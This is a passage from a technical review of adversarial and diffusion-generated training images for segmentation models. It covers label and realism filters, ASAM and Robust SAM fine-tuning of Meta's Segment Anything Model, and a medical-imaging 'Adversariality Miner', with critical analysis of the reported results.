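Another safeguard is to run a second model on the finished images and discard those where its prediction doesn't match the label. This works best if the second model makes different mistakes from the target model. Suppose a search yields 1,000 images and 100 are mislabelled, about the rate that reviewers found for AdvDiff's digits. The second model's prediction matches the label for 70% of the correctly labelled images and 5% of the mislabelled ones. Keeping only the matches leaves 630 correctly labelled images and 5 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 10% to under 1%. But the filter also discards 270 correctly labelled images that both models get wrong, and these may be the most useful for training.

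The checking model can also be wrong because generated images differ from the images it was trained on. Li, Keuper and colleagues measured how well images from T2I-Adapter, a smaller alternative to ControlNet, matched their masks. The mIoU was 37.1% with a standard segmentation model and 44.7% with one trained on more varied styles, so part of the apparent mismatch was the first model's error.

A filter for realism does not need the label. Aithal and colleagues noticed that in-between samples usually keep changing during the last few denoising steps, while good samples settle. On synthetic datasets, discarding samples that changed too much removed over 95% of the impossible ones and kept 96% of the rest. Those samples were generated without an adversarial search, which might find unrealistic images that settle just as good ones do. The filter also can't detect wrong labels, since an image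 of a 5 labeled "3" may still settle.

Human reviewers can judge both realism and label correctness, and they are reliable on simple images. In a study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Masks are harder to review because a reviewer can easily overlook a boundary that is wrong by three pixels. Reviewing a large dataset is also a lot of work, since five opinions on each of 50,000 images means 250,000 judgements.

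### Why no measure proves realism

The five common measures of realism compare an image, or a set of images, with different things and miss different faults.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a projection | An image and the nearest point on a learned manifold | Unrealistic images that the generator itself makes |
| FID | Two sets of images | A few bad images in a large set |
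| No-reference quality score | An image and patterns learned from quality ratings | Attractive pictures of impossible things |
| Diffusion likelihood | An image and a learned density | In-between images with a fairly high density |
| Human judgement | An image and the viewer's experience | Faint noise and small mask errors |

No realism check can prove that an image is on the manifold, because nobody has the true manifold to compare it with. The distance from an image to its projection is reliable only if the learned manifold is accurate. Jang and colleagues moved points 0.2 away from their true curves and used a generator to project them back. With generators that ignored the classes, the projected points landed an average of 0.65 to 1.52 from where they should have been, farther off than before projection. Some landed on the wrong class's curve and others on a bridge between classes. Using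 one Gaussian per class reduced the average error to between 0.15 and 0.44. A large distance doesn't prove that an image is unrealistic either, since the generator may be unable to reproduce some real images.

FID hardly changes when only a few images are bad. If 1% of the images have features that lie an average distance D from the rest, the overall mean moves by 0.01D, and the part of FID that compares means rises by at most about 0.0001D² if the real and generated means were equal before. A search may find only a few bad images per class, but training on them can still do harm.

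No-reference scores rate an image without comparing it with an original. Li, Xiao and Tang use such scores for ASAM's images. ACA's altered images scored higher than the photographs they came from. Zhang and colleagues report an aesthetic score of 6.31 for ControlNet's images and 6.32 for images from Stable Diffusion without a mask. ControlNet's images had an IoU of only 0.35 with their masks, and the aesthetic score barely reflected this mismatch.

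Likelihood is an imperfect test of realism, though it seems more principled because natural images should be probable and other images improbable. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a diffusion model's last step adds Gaussian uncertainty, so its density is above zero everywhere. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off. A high density also doesn't guarantee that an image is realistic. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. A point at the centre thus has a higher density than any typical sample but looks nothing like one.

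People are good at noticing a sixth finger but can't see most pixel attacks, so an off-manifold photograph may look real to them.

### Passing attacked images through a diffusion model

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, tested whether a diffusion model can be used to detect attacks that people can't see. They used DDIM inversion to turn clean and attacked images into noise, then ran the sampler forwards to reconstruct the images. If attacked images lie off the model's learned manifold, this process should leave different traces in them than in clean images. For each attack, they trained a classifier to tell reconstructed clean images from reconstructed attacked ones, using 10,000 of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

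On ImageNet, the detector was right 93.2% of the time for PGD with a limit of 1/255 and 99.8% for a limit of 8/255. The weaker attack was detectable only with a long round trip, with accuracy rising from 53% at 250 steps to 80% at 500 and 96% at 2,000. A detector did poorly on attacks it had not been trained on.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples don't belong to the diffusion model's learned manifold. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. A detector needs only some regular difference between two sets of images, so this one may have learned the traces of particular attacks, which would explain why it fails on new ones. Spectral Defense, a detector that uses an image's frequencies instead of a diffusion model, reached 97.1% on AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 95.8% for the diffusion-based detector.

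The detector's result for DiffAttack matters most for on-manifold examples, because DiffAttack searches a diffusion model's latent space. The detector identified DiffAttack's images 99.9% of the time, but these images came from a separate, compressed version of ImageNet and had blank borders added to reach the required size. Unless the clean images were prepared the same way, the detector could have learned to recognise the borders. DiffAttack's images have also passed through a generator, which may leave its own traces. A fairer comparison would use clean photographs passed through the same generator without an attack.

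### Using a learned distribution to leave the manifold

A model of natural images can also supply directions for an attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, use a diffusion model to attack segmentation networks without access to any segmentation network. They train it to generate images both with and without a mask y. By Bayes' rule, the difference between its two scores shows how to make the mask fit the image better:

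$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Classifier-free guidance uses the same difference to make images follow a prompt. The attack moves in the opposite direction, changing each pixel in steps of 2/255 up to a total of 8/255.

The 2024 preprint of the paper reports tests on camouflaged objects, such as animals. The attack reduced the correlation between predicted and true masks from 0.80 to 0.50 for one network and from 0.68 to 0.36 for another. Attacks made on one segmentation network and tried on a different one did less damage. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with many object classes, the new attack was weaker, lowering one network's mIoU from 0.71 to 0.57, while the best attack made on another network lowered it to 0.37. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that their scores don't lead directly to the mistakes a segmentation network makes most easily when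 there are many classes.

They describe the attack as pushing images into low-density regions, away from the natural image manifold. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because reversing it lowers p(x|y) but raises p(x), the density of the image regardless of its mask. The images probably leave the manifold because the attack changes pixels independently and keeps only the sign of each change, which produces noise that a camera would not record.

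The resulting images keep their correct masks, because a change of 8/255 is too small to move an object, but they fail the realism condition. The attack is also designed to lower a diffusion model's estimate of how well the mask fits the image, so a label check that uses this estimate could reject a correct mask because of noise that nobody can see.

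## Fine-tuning the Segment Anything Model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, cuts objects out of pictures. The user marks an object with a point or a box, and SAM returns a mask for it without naming it. Meta trained SAM on SA-1B, a collection of 11 million photographs with about a hundred masks each. ASAM, which Li and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, is SAM fine-tuned on adversarial images from a diffusion model. ASAM was slightly more accurate than SAM on natural images, but versions that left out part of the fine-tuning method or tuned more of the model performed worse than the original SAM.

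### The argument from language models

Adversarial training often lowers an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs but tends to raise a language model's. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial text being natural while pixel noise is not, so they expect that natural adversarial images should help a vision model too. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) made this argument earlier in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, pointing out that people make typos, so a model that learns to handle misspelled text will encounter such text again.

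The language research behind this argument mostly trained on what this report calls off-manifold examples. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran a version of PGD on word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model turns words into, and left the words themselves unchanged. They state that they did not aim to produce actual adversarial examples, and that their attack can make changes that are impossible in real text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) had used the same kind of perturbation in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* and noted that the result "does not map to any word".

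Adversarial noise on the embeddings still improved accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' method raised the language model BERT's overall score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. In one comparison on three of the tasks, plain PGD on the embeddings improved RoBERTa on two and made it slightly worse on the third. Miyato and colleagues cut a film-review classifier's error from 7.39% to 5.91% with a variant that also uses unlabelled reviews. Random noise on the embeddings always helped less than adversarial noise. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly tests the model.

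The best support for the naturalness argument comes from translation. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) replaced real words with other real words. They used a language model to generate ten plausible substitutes for each word to be replaced, then chose the one whose embedding lay most nearly in the direction that raises the translation loss. Training on the altered sentences improved translation of ordinary text by up to 2.8 points from Chinese to English and by 1.6 from English to German, on the 100-point BLEU scale. Natural adversarial text can therefore help, but the embedding results show that adversarial training can help a language model even without natural text.

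Replacing actual words also brings back the problem of wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues illustrate how fragile translation is with a Chinese sentence in which "he" becomes "she". If that change were made in a training pair and the old English translation were kept, the translation would be wrong. Zhu and colleagues perturbed embeddings partly because nobody knew how to guarantee, without asking people, that replacing a word preserves the label.

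The evidence from images is no cleaner. Mao and colleagues' method, Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a VQGAN, an autoencoder that describes each patch of an image with the nearest entry from a fixed list of "visual words". If Q stands for encoding and decoding an image this way, DAT trains on

$$x_{\text{adv}} = Q\big(x + \alpha\,\nabla_{\hat x} L(\hat x, y)\big), \qquad \hat x = Q(x)$$

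with α = 0.1. It adds a little of the loss gradient to the photograph, and Q turns the sum back into visual words. DAT raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 76.52% and that of a vision transformer from 79.91% to 81.46%. It also improved four small object detectors by 0.1 to 0.9 points. But in the same comparison, Pyramid Adversarial Training, which perturbs pixels, brought the transformer to 81.68%. Realistic examples were therefore not necessary for a gain in accuracy on images either.

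### How ASAM makes its training images

Li and colleagues describe their training set as 1% of SA-1B. The commands that they published with their code process 11,187 images, which is about 0.1% of 11 million. For each photograph, the procedure is:

1. Write a caption automatically with BLIP-2, a captioning model.
2. Find the starting noise by DDIM inversion in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 steps, and correct the reconstruction with null-text optimisation.
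3. Change the starting noise over ten attack iterations to raise SAM's loss, while a ControlNet trained on SA-1B's masks holds the picture to its mask.
4. Pair the final picture with the photograph's original masks.

The search in step 3 is the one from Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), with the mask m as an extra input to the sampler Ω:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(S(\Omega(z_T+\delta,\, m)),\, m\big)$$

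S is SAM, and δ stays within a fixed limit. The mask appears twice because it is both an input to the generator and the ground-truth label for SAM. If the generated image doesn't match the mask, the label is wrong.

Li, Xiao and Tang also use ACA's gradient shortcut in *Supplementary Material for ASAM*, so the search needs no backward pass through the 50 denoising steps.

It is not clear how far the search may move the noise. The paper gives a limit of 0.02, but the published command sets a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.02, and selects norm 2. If that means Euclidean length, as it usually does, the limit is very tight. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers and a length of about 128, so a change of length 0.2 moves a typical number by only 0.0016 standard deviations, whereas ACA allowed 0.1.

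Fine-tuning changes only SAM's output tokens, a few learned vectors that the mask decoder combines with the image features to draw a mask. They make up about 0.001% of the model, or roughly a thousand of its 94 million parameters. Li and colleagues used eight A6000 graphics cards. Training ASAM is practical because they made the adversarial examples only once, against the original SAM. ACA needed 125 seconds per image on a faster card. At that speed, one card would take 16 days to make examples from 11,187 images, and repeating that for every pass through the data would be impractical.

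### Accuracy on natural images

Li and colleagues tested the smallest version of SAM, before and after tuning, on 14 datasets that included street scenes, wildlife, parking lots and boulders. mIoU rose on all 14, by 1.3 points on average. The smallest gain was 0.2 points, on microscope images of cells (BBBC038v1), and the largest was 3.9, on cluttered recycling waste (ZeroWaste-f). The breadth of the gains is the most convincing part of the result, since none of the training images came from these 14 datasets. However, the HRSOD test is not entirely independent, because the published training command uses images from the same collection for validation.

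The supplement reports the result separately for five of the datasets, with varying numbers of adversarial training images. COCO contains everyday photographs, and LVIS adds masks for rarer objects in those photographs.

| Training images | ADE20K | VOC 2012 | Cityscapes | COCO | LVIS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SAM) | 74.7 | 79.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 56.3 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 73.8 |
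| 3,000 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 55.6 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 73.6 |
| 8,000 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 81.0 | 74.3 |
| 10,000 | 75.5 | 80.6 | 56.0 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| 15,000 | 75.6 | 80.5 | 56.1 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 74.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more images keep improving the model, but the gain has nearly stopped by 10,000. They also stress that 1,000 images already help. Most of that early gain comes from Cityscapes, where 1,000 images did better than 15,000. The other four datasets improved by an average of only 0.2 points. The dip at 3,000 images suggests that differences of 0.2 may be due to chance, so the smallest gains among the 14 datasets may be too.

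The benefit shrinks as SAM gets larger. On the same five datasets, tuning added 1.3 points to the smallest SAM, 0.6 to the middle one and 0.3 to the largest. The middle one scores 75.6 without tuning, more than the smallest does with it, so a user who can run the middle one gains more by switching to it than by tuning the smallest.

ASAM keeps SAM's architecture, so it can replace SAM inside other systems. HQ-SAM, a version of SAM that draws finer boundaries, improved from 86.3 to 86.8 mIoU on average over four datasets when it was built on ASAM, and its score around object boundaries rose from 78.1 to 78.9. SAM-Adapter, which adapts SAM to special tasks, also improved with ASAM as its base. Its error in detecting shadows fell from 5.44 to 4.58, and its score for matching the structure of camouflaged objects in the CAMO dataset rose from 0.764 to 0.798. Li and colleagues also applied the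 method to EfficientSAM, a faster version of SAM, and report gains on 16 datasets.

The camouflage result is consistent with the training images shown in the supplement. In some, the search made the object and its background more alike, and in others it added fine detail. These are plausible hard cases, but we can't tell from a few selected images how common they are among the 11,000.

All these tests measure accuracy on natural images, and none includes an attack on the tuned model. Classifiers that other researchers trained on latent examples usually stayed as easy to fool with PGD as before, so there is no reason to assume that ASAM resists pixel noise. The "adversarial" in its name refers to how Li and colleagues made the training images.

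### Why incomplete versions made SAM worse

The ablation, in which Li and colleagues removed parts of the recipe, is more informative than the main result. The table gives mIoU after fine-tuning; without it, SAM scores about 76.

| Training images | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without ControlNet | 59.1 | 54.3 |
| Reconstruction with ControlNet | 69.3 | 77.6 |

Three of the four versions damaged the model, by 7 to 22 points. The complete recipe improved it by little more than 1.

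Plain reconstructions lower the score by about 17 points, even though they are supposed to look the same as the original photographs. In ACA's tests, reconstruction barely affected the accuracy of classifiers. The difference is probably due to the labels. If a dog's outline moves by five pixels, a classifier's label is still right, but the mask is wrong all along the edge. Many of SA-1B's masks cover small parts such as a button or a wheel, where a shift of five pixels can leave little overlap.

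The search raised the score by 8.3 points with ControlNet but lowered it by 4.8 without it. This is the pattern to expect if a search for high loss favours wrongly labelled images unless something keeps each image matched to its mask. Among the studies covered so far, this is the clearest evidence that keeping labels correct can determine whether adversarial images help or harm a segmentation model.

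But label errors alone don't easily explain the whole table. Reconstructions with ControlNet still left SAM about 7 points below its starting level. If bad masks caused that loss, the same generator should also produce bad masks during the search, and the search should select them. Instead, adding the search turned the 7-point loss into a gain. This is especially odd if the limit on the noise is as tight as the published command suggests, because the images with and without the search would be almost identical.

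More mundane explanations are possible. Li and colleagues may have chosen the learning rate and the number of epochs to suit the complete recipe, which would mean the other versions trained for too long. The published commands also name different ControlNet files for inversion and for the search. If the files hold different weights, the versions may differ in more than the search. Fine-tuning SAM on the 11,187 original photographs with the same settings would be a useful control. SAM was already trained on these images and their masks are correct, so a drop of several points would show that the fine-tuning procedure itself harms performance.

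In the supplement, Li and colleagues also used the complete recipe's images to tune more of the model. Tuning the whole mask decoder lowered mIoU on Cityscapes from 54.1 to 45.4, and tuning all of SAM lowered the five-dataset average from 73.2 to 67.5. Tuning a thousand parameters on these images had improved SAM, but tuning all 94 million made it worse. The images may contain enough faulty masks or generator artefacts to mislead the model when more of its parameters can change. Alternatively, 11,000 images may be too few to retrain a model that learned from 11 million.

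### Whether the rival methods had a fair chance

Li and colleagues compare ASAM with SAM tuned on PGD examples, on DAT examples, and on images from *DatasetDM* (2023). They report that ASAM clearly outperformed all three. They take this as support for natural adversarial examples, but that conclusion holds only if they ran each alternative with suitable settings.

DAT tuning failed to improve SAM, although DAT had improved both classifiers and detectors in tests by its designers, Mao and colleagues. They found that the result depends on the strength α and on the autoencoder. Raising α to 0.4 made a ResNet-50 more robust to attack but less accurate on shifted data. A weaker autoencoder reduced ImageNet accuracy to 75.23%, below that of ordinary training. Among detectors, they used DAT only on those with inputs smaller than 512 pixels, because the VQGAN's computation grows quickly with image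 size. SAM takes images 1,024 pixels wide. An autoencoder can also easily blur SAM's small masks, so a setting that works for classification may work poorly for SAM.

DatasetDM generates new images from text and uses a trained decoder to predict their masks from the diffusion model's internal features. DatasetDM reports large gains in segmenting known classes and in tests on unfamiliar domains. However, SAM has to outline any object or part that a user points at, so predicted masks of whole objects are a poor substitute for SA-1B's detailed masks. ASAM starts from SA-1B's own masks, so its advantage over DatasetDM may come entirely from better labels rather than from the adversarial search.

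Pyramid Adversarial Training shows that pixel attacks can raise accuracy when the training is designed to do so, so one poor PGD baseline is weak evidence about pixel attacks in general. Results in ASAM's own ablation vary by 23 points as parts of the recipe are added or removed, so a rival method could plausibly gain or lose the 1.3 points in question through its settings alone.

### Tuning SAM to resist attacks

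SAM is easy to attack. *Attack-SAM* (2023), the first study of attacks on SAM, used faint pixel noise to make its masks disappear, even when the attacker did not know the user's prompt. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tuned SAM specifically to resist such noise.

Long and colleagues first built a stronger attack, because noise made for point prompts often fails on box prompts, and vice versa. SAM's encoder represents an image as a stack of feature maps, or channels. They set each channel to zero in turn and measured how much the mask changed with a point prompt and with a box prompt. They kept the channels that were among the five most important for both, then optimised pixel noise over 20 steps to push those channels towards the negative of their normal values. They counted an attack as successful only if the new mask overlapped the original by less than 50% for both prompts.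 With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded on 60% of COCO images, 63% of VOC images and 76% of SA-1B images.

For the defence, they changed 512 numbers in the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder. Singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix W into three parts:

$$W = U P V^{\top}$$

The columns of U and V describe patterns that the layer passes on, and the diagonal matrix P sets how strongly the layer passes on each one. Training adjusts only P, so it can weaken a pattern that carries mostly adversarial noise, but it can't create a new one.

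Long and colleagues trained on attacked VOC images paired with the true masks. The table gives mIoU under their cross-prompt attack and on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Box, before | Box, after | Point, before | Point, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 | 35.0 | 87.1 | 80.9 | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| COCO | 5.9 | 29.6 | 78.8 | 64.2 | 38.1 | 54.8 |
| SA-1B | 8.1 | 36.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 28.7 |

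The tuned model recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the correct overlap under attack, but it loses 6 to 20 points on unaltered images with box prompts. Long and colleagues say their method preserves SAM's original performance as far as possible, which is true relative to the four other tuning methods they compared. SAM-LoRA, for example, fell to 63.4 on VOC with box prompts. However, the drop from 94 to 74 on the data SAM learned from is still large.

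The improvement with point prompts on VOC and COCO probably has little to do with robustness. A point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. VOC's masks cover whole objects, so tuning on them trains SAM to segment the person, which is also the correct answer in VOC and COCO. The score fell on SA-1B, which contains many masks of parts.

The results under attack may also overstate how well the defence works. Long and colleagues describe a fixed set of attacked images, with 70% of the VOC portion used for training and the rest for testing. The noise appears to come from attacks on the original SAM, but an attacker who had the tuned model could compute new noise against it. Measuring how well the tuned model resists such noise would require running the attack again on that model.

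ASAM and Robust SAM both change about a thousand parameters or fewer, and both studies got worse results when they changed many more. On COCO with box prompts, ASAM gained 1.9 points, while Robust SAM lost 14.6 but became partly resistant to adversarial attacks. Neither study ran the other's main test, so it is unknown whether training on both kinds of image could combine the benefits.

### SAM 2 and SAM 3

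No one seems to have independently replicated ASAM or adapted it to Meta's later models. AVDM, a method for medical images, uses a similar approach. Research on the later models has focused on attacks. Against SAM 2, which also segments video, Long and colleagues' noise succeeded on 33% to 37% of images, about half its success rate against SAM.

SAM 3 takes a concept, such as a short phrase, and finds every matching object, so it must also decide whether the concept is present. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies that decision as a new weak point that universal attacks, which use one noise pattern on many images, can exploit. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) looks for noise that keeps working when the user changes the prompt. An ASAM-style search against SAM 3 would need correct answers for this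 decision as well as correct masks. For example, if the generator added a second dog to an image, every existing mask could still be accurate, but the new dog would have no mask.

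## Which hard examples help medical segmentation

Labelled medical scans are scarce because a specialist has to draw every mask, so generated training images could be especially useful. Many of the structures are also small, so a misplaced mask is a serious error. The ASAM experiments suggested that searching for high loss helps only if the masks stay correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization*, ask more broadly which hard examples improve a medical segmentation model. They conclude that hard images from an unmodified diffusion sampler help the model and that images altered by an attack harm it. The first conclusion has good support, but two earlier studies of colonoscopy images found that attacks can help too.

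### The size and direction of the gradient

Suppose a segmentation model with parameters θ takes one training step of size γ on synthetic images. If the loss on those images has gradient g_syn, the new parameters are θ′ = θ − γg_syn. The gain is the resulting drop in the loss on unseen real images, whose gradient is g_real. For a small step it is approximately

$$L_{\text{real}}(\theta) - L_{\text{real}}(\theta') \;\approx\; \gamma\, g_{\text{syn}}\cdot g_{\text{real}} \;=\; \gamma\,\lVert g_{\text{syn}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{real}}\rVert\cos\zeta$$

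where ζ is the angle between the two gradients. The choice of synthetic images doesn't affect g_real, so it can change the gain only through the length of g_syn and the angle.

A longer gradient can help less if it is poorly aligned with g_real. Let g_real be (1, 0) and γ be 0.1. Image set A has the gradient (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, so the gain is 0.08. Set B has the gradient (0.6, 2.94), which is three times as long but has a cosine of only 0.2, so the gain is 0.06. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, this reduces each gain by ½γ² times the squared length of the gradient, which is 0.005 for A and 0.045 for B. The gains are then 0.075 and 0.015.

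Zhang and colleagues treat the average loss on the synthetic images, which they call "synthetic adversariality", as the length term and the angle as a matter of image quality. They argue that because diffusion models already make realistic medical images, raising the loss now helps more than raising the quality.

Both of these links are loose. If a model's probability for a pixel's correct class falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the gradient with respect to the pixel's score grows only from 0.90 to 0.99. The angle depends on the mask as well as on image quality. A perfectly realistic scan with the wrong mask has a high loss, and its gradient may point away from g_real, in which case training on it makes the model worse.

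### Native and artificial hard examples

Zhang and colleagues call a hard example native if the diffusion model would produce it by ordinary sampling, and artificial if an attack made it hard. To compare the two, they generated images with and without adversarial guidance from the same starting noise. According to PaperNotes' *Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization*, a web summary of the study, the images in each pair differed only by a perturbation too faint to see. Guidance raised the FID from 65 to between 90 and 102. In terms of the formula, it made the gradient longer but worsened the angle.

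Native hard examples, which are generated without any search, are rare. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,128 colonoscopy images this way, as many as in the real training set, and measured a segmentation model's loss on each. Only 86 images had a loss above 0.4. Training on all 1,128 raised the model's Dice by 5.05 points, and training on just those 86 raised it by 3.37. Training on the 25 images with a loss above 0.5 raised it by 1.13.

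The results don't show that 7.6% of the images contributed two-thirds of the gain, as PaperNotes concludes, because the other 1,042 images might also have added three or four points on their own. Gains from extra data usually level off, so any small subset looks efficient per image. The right comparison is between these 86 images and 86 picked at random.

### The Adversariality Miner

Zhang and colleagues' method for finding more native hard examples is the Adversariality Miner, a small network that changes the distribution from which the sampler draws its starting noise. The diffusion model and the segmentation model stay frozen. The Miner works as follows:

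1. Take a real training mask, flip or rescale it at random, and draw random noise.
2. Run the diffusion model once on the noise and the mask to get its first denoising prediction.
3. Feed this prediction to the Miner, which outputs a shift Δμ in the mean and a change ΔΣ in the variance for every number in the noise.
4. Draw fresh noise ε′ and compute the new starting noise, Δμ + √(1+ΔΣ) ε′.
5. Run the ordinary DDIM sampler from there, with the same mask.

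According to PaperNotes, the Miner takes the first denoising prediction as input because that prediction shows how the diffusion model responds to the noise, while raw noise carries no meaning. Step 4 draws new noise, so the noise from step 1 affects the final image only through the predicted shift.

To train the Miner, Zhang and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\kappa,\; L(f(x),y)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\Big(\mathcal{N}(\Delta\mu,\, I+\Delta\Sigma)\,\big\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\Big)$$

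where f is the segmentation model, x the generated image and y its mask. The first term rewards a high loss but stops growing at κ = 0.5, so the Miner gains nothing by making an image harder than that. The second term, with β = 0.001, penalises noise distributions that differ from the standard normal one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each number in the noise is ½(Δμ² + ΔΣ − ln(1 + ΔΣ)).

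For a 256 by 256 image, Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 4,096 numbers. Shifting every one by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.001 × 4,096 × 0.005, or about 0.02, which a small rise in the loss can offset. Shifting every one by 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.51, which is more than the capped loss can offset, so a shift that large can't improve the Miner's objective. Shifts of 0.3 or 0.4 can still improve it if they raise the loss enough, though a shift of that size in all 4,096 numbers would be very unusual in ordinary noise. The penalty is therefore a fairly weak guarantee that the images are ones the sampler would normally make.

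Zhang and colleagues show in *Supplementary Material for “Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization”* that the average Δμ and ΔΣ stayed within about 0.00003 of zero during training. However, large positive and negative shifts could cancel out in that average.

The supplement also shows that, apart from the cap on the loss, this objective has the same ideal solution as adversarial guidance, which is the natural distribution multiplied by exp(λL), with λ = 1/β. So the searches for native and artificial examples have the same target but fail in different ways. Guidance can push an image off the manifold at any step, while the Miner can only choose where the sampler starts.

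The cap matters a good deal. By PaperNotes' estimate from the paper's plots, setting κ too high raised the FID to about 98 and left the segmentation model 2.9 Dice points worse than with no synthetic images. Leaving the sampler unmodified is therefore not enough to prevent this damage.

Training takes 3,000 iterations and uses 10 DDIM sampling steps instead of the usual 50. The constant-score shortcut avoids backpropagation through those steps. The Miner's images stay easy at first and then become hard quite suddenly, usually within 1,500 iterations.

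### Gains on heart, abdominal and colonoscopy images

Zhang and colleagues tested the Miner on heart MRI (ACDC), abdominal CT (Synapse) and colonoscopy images (Polyps). They first trained a segmentation model on real images, then continued training it on equal numbers of real and synthetic ones. The next table shows how many Dice points nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation network, gained over the model trained only on real images, for three diffusion models. The figures come from PaperNotes.

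| Diffusion model | Sampling | ACDC | Synapse | Polyps | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegDiff | Plain | 1.83 | 2.05 | 2.36 | 149.3 |
| SegDiff | Miner | 5.19 | 6.43 | 5.88 | 157.8 |
| SiameseDiff | Plain | 3.06 | 4.13 | 5.05 | 104.7 |
| SiameseDiff | Miner | 8.14 | 7.22 | 10.25 | 115.0 |
| DiffBoost | Plain | 3.50 | 4.09 | 3.98 | 97.8 |
| DiffBoost | Miner | 8.56 | 9.12 | 7.36 | 109.1 |

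The Miner improved on plain sampling by 3.1 to 5.2 points in all nine cases, although it made the FID slightly worse. These gains are large compared with ASAM's 1.3 points of mIoU on everyday photographs.

The fair comparison is between the Miner and plain sampling. The gains over the original model are harder to interpret because the models trained on synthetic images also received extra training and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The baseline appears to be the model before this extra training. Training it further on only real images, with CutMix, would show how much of the gain comes from the synthetic images.

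The supplement also tests whether images that are hard for one network help another. The second network is SwinUNet, which uses a transformer instead of nnU-Net's convolutions. The gains are again in Dice points.

| Loss used for the search | Network trained | ACDC | Synapse | Polyps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | nnU-Net | – | 4.09 | 5.05 |
| nnU-Net | nnU-Net | 6.93 | 9.12 | 10.25 |
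| SwinUNet | nnU-Net | 5.17 | 8.44 | 8.98 |
| None (plain sampling) | SwinUNet | – | 3.17 | 4.38 |
| SwinUNet | SwinUNet | 5.40 | 8.75 | 9.09 |
| nnU-Net | SwinUNet | 5.33 | 7.04 | 8.15 |

On Synapse and Polyps, images made for the other network kept 69% to 86% of the Miner's advantage over plain sampling. Much less would carry over if the Miner mostly exploited weaknesses specific to one network. Some masks could still be wrong, since a mask that doesn't match its image gives both networks a high loss. The choice of loss made little difference on Synapse, where nnU-Net gained 8.5 to 10.5 points with each of cross-entropy, Dice loss, their sum and a fourth variant.

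The Miner also helped on images from other sources. PaperNotes reports that on ETIS, a colonoscopy dataset recorded with different equipment, the gain was 7.8 points with the Miner and 2.5 with plain sampling. For models trained on heart CT and tested on MRI, or the reverse, the Miner raised the average gain from 10 points to 19. With six times as many generated polyp images as real ones, the gain was 14.9 with the Miner and 3.9 without it. All these tests measure accuracy on natural images, not resistance to attack.

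Generating an image takes 4.09 seconds with the Miner and 3.42 seconds without it. Hard examples can also be collected without the Miner by generating plain images and keeping only the hard ones. If 7.6% of plain images have a loss above 0.4, collecting 1,128 hard ones would require generating about 14,800 images, which would take 14 hours. The Miner generates 1,128 images in about 1.3 hours, plus the time needed to train it.

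### Comparison with attacks and filtering

Zhang and colleagues compared the Miner with other ways of making synthetic data that leave the diffusion model unchanged. Every method used the same diffusion model and produced as many images as there were real ones. The comparison included AdvDiffuser, which runs PGD inside the sampler; Diff-PGD, which the researchers applied to finished synthetic images; and Prompt2Perturb, which adjusts the text side of the model. According to PaperNotes, all three gave smaller gains than plain sampling. DiffAug, which partly noises an image and then denoises it, made the segmentation model worse on several benchmarks.

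The Miner's closest competitor was GAL, which generates ordinary samples and filters them until enough pass a validation score. On Polyps with nnU-Net, GAL added 6.99 points, compared with 5.05 for plain sampling and 10.25 for the Miner. GAL also leaves the sampler unchanged, so its second place fits the view that native examples are the useful ones.

The comparison is less fair to the attacks. AdvDiffuser, Diff-PGD and Prompt2Perturb are designed to fool models, and Zhang and colleagues mostly kept their default settings, changing them only when a method produced degenerate images. They gave AdvDiffuser one attack update per sample, for instance. The Miner used a cap that they recommend after trying several values, and it also did harm without a suitable cap. Weaker versions of the same attacks might have helped.

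### Does the formula explain the results?

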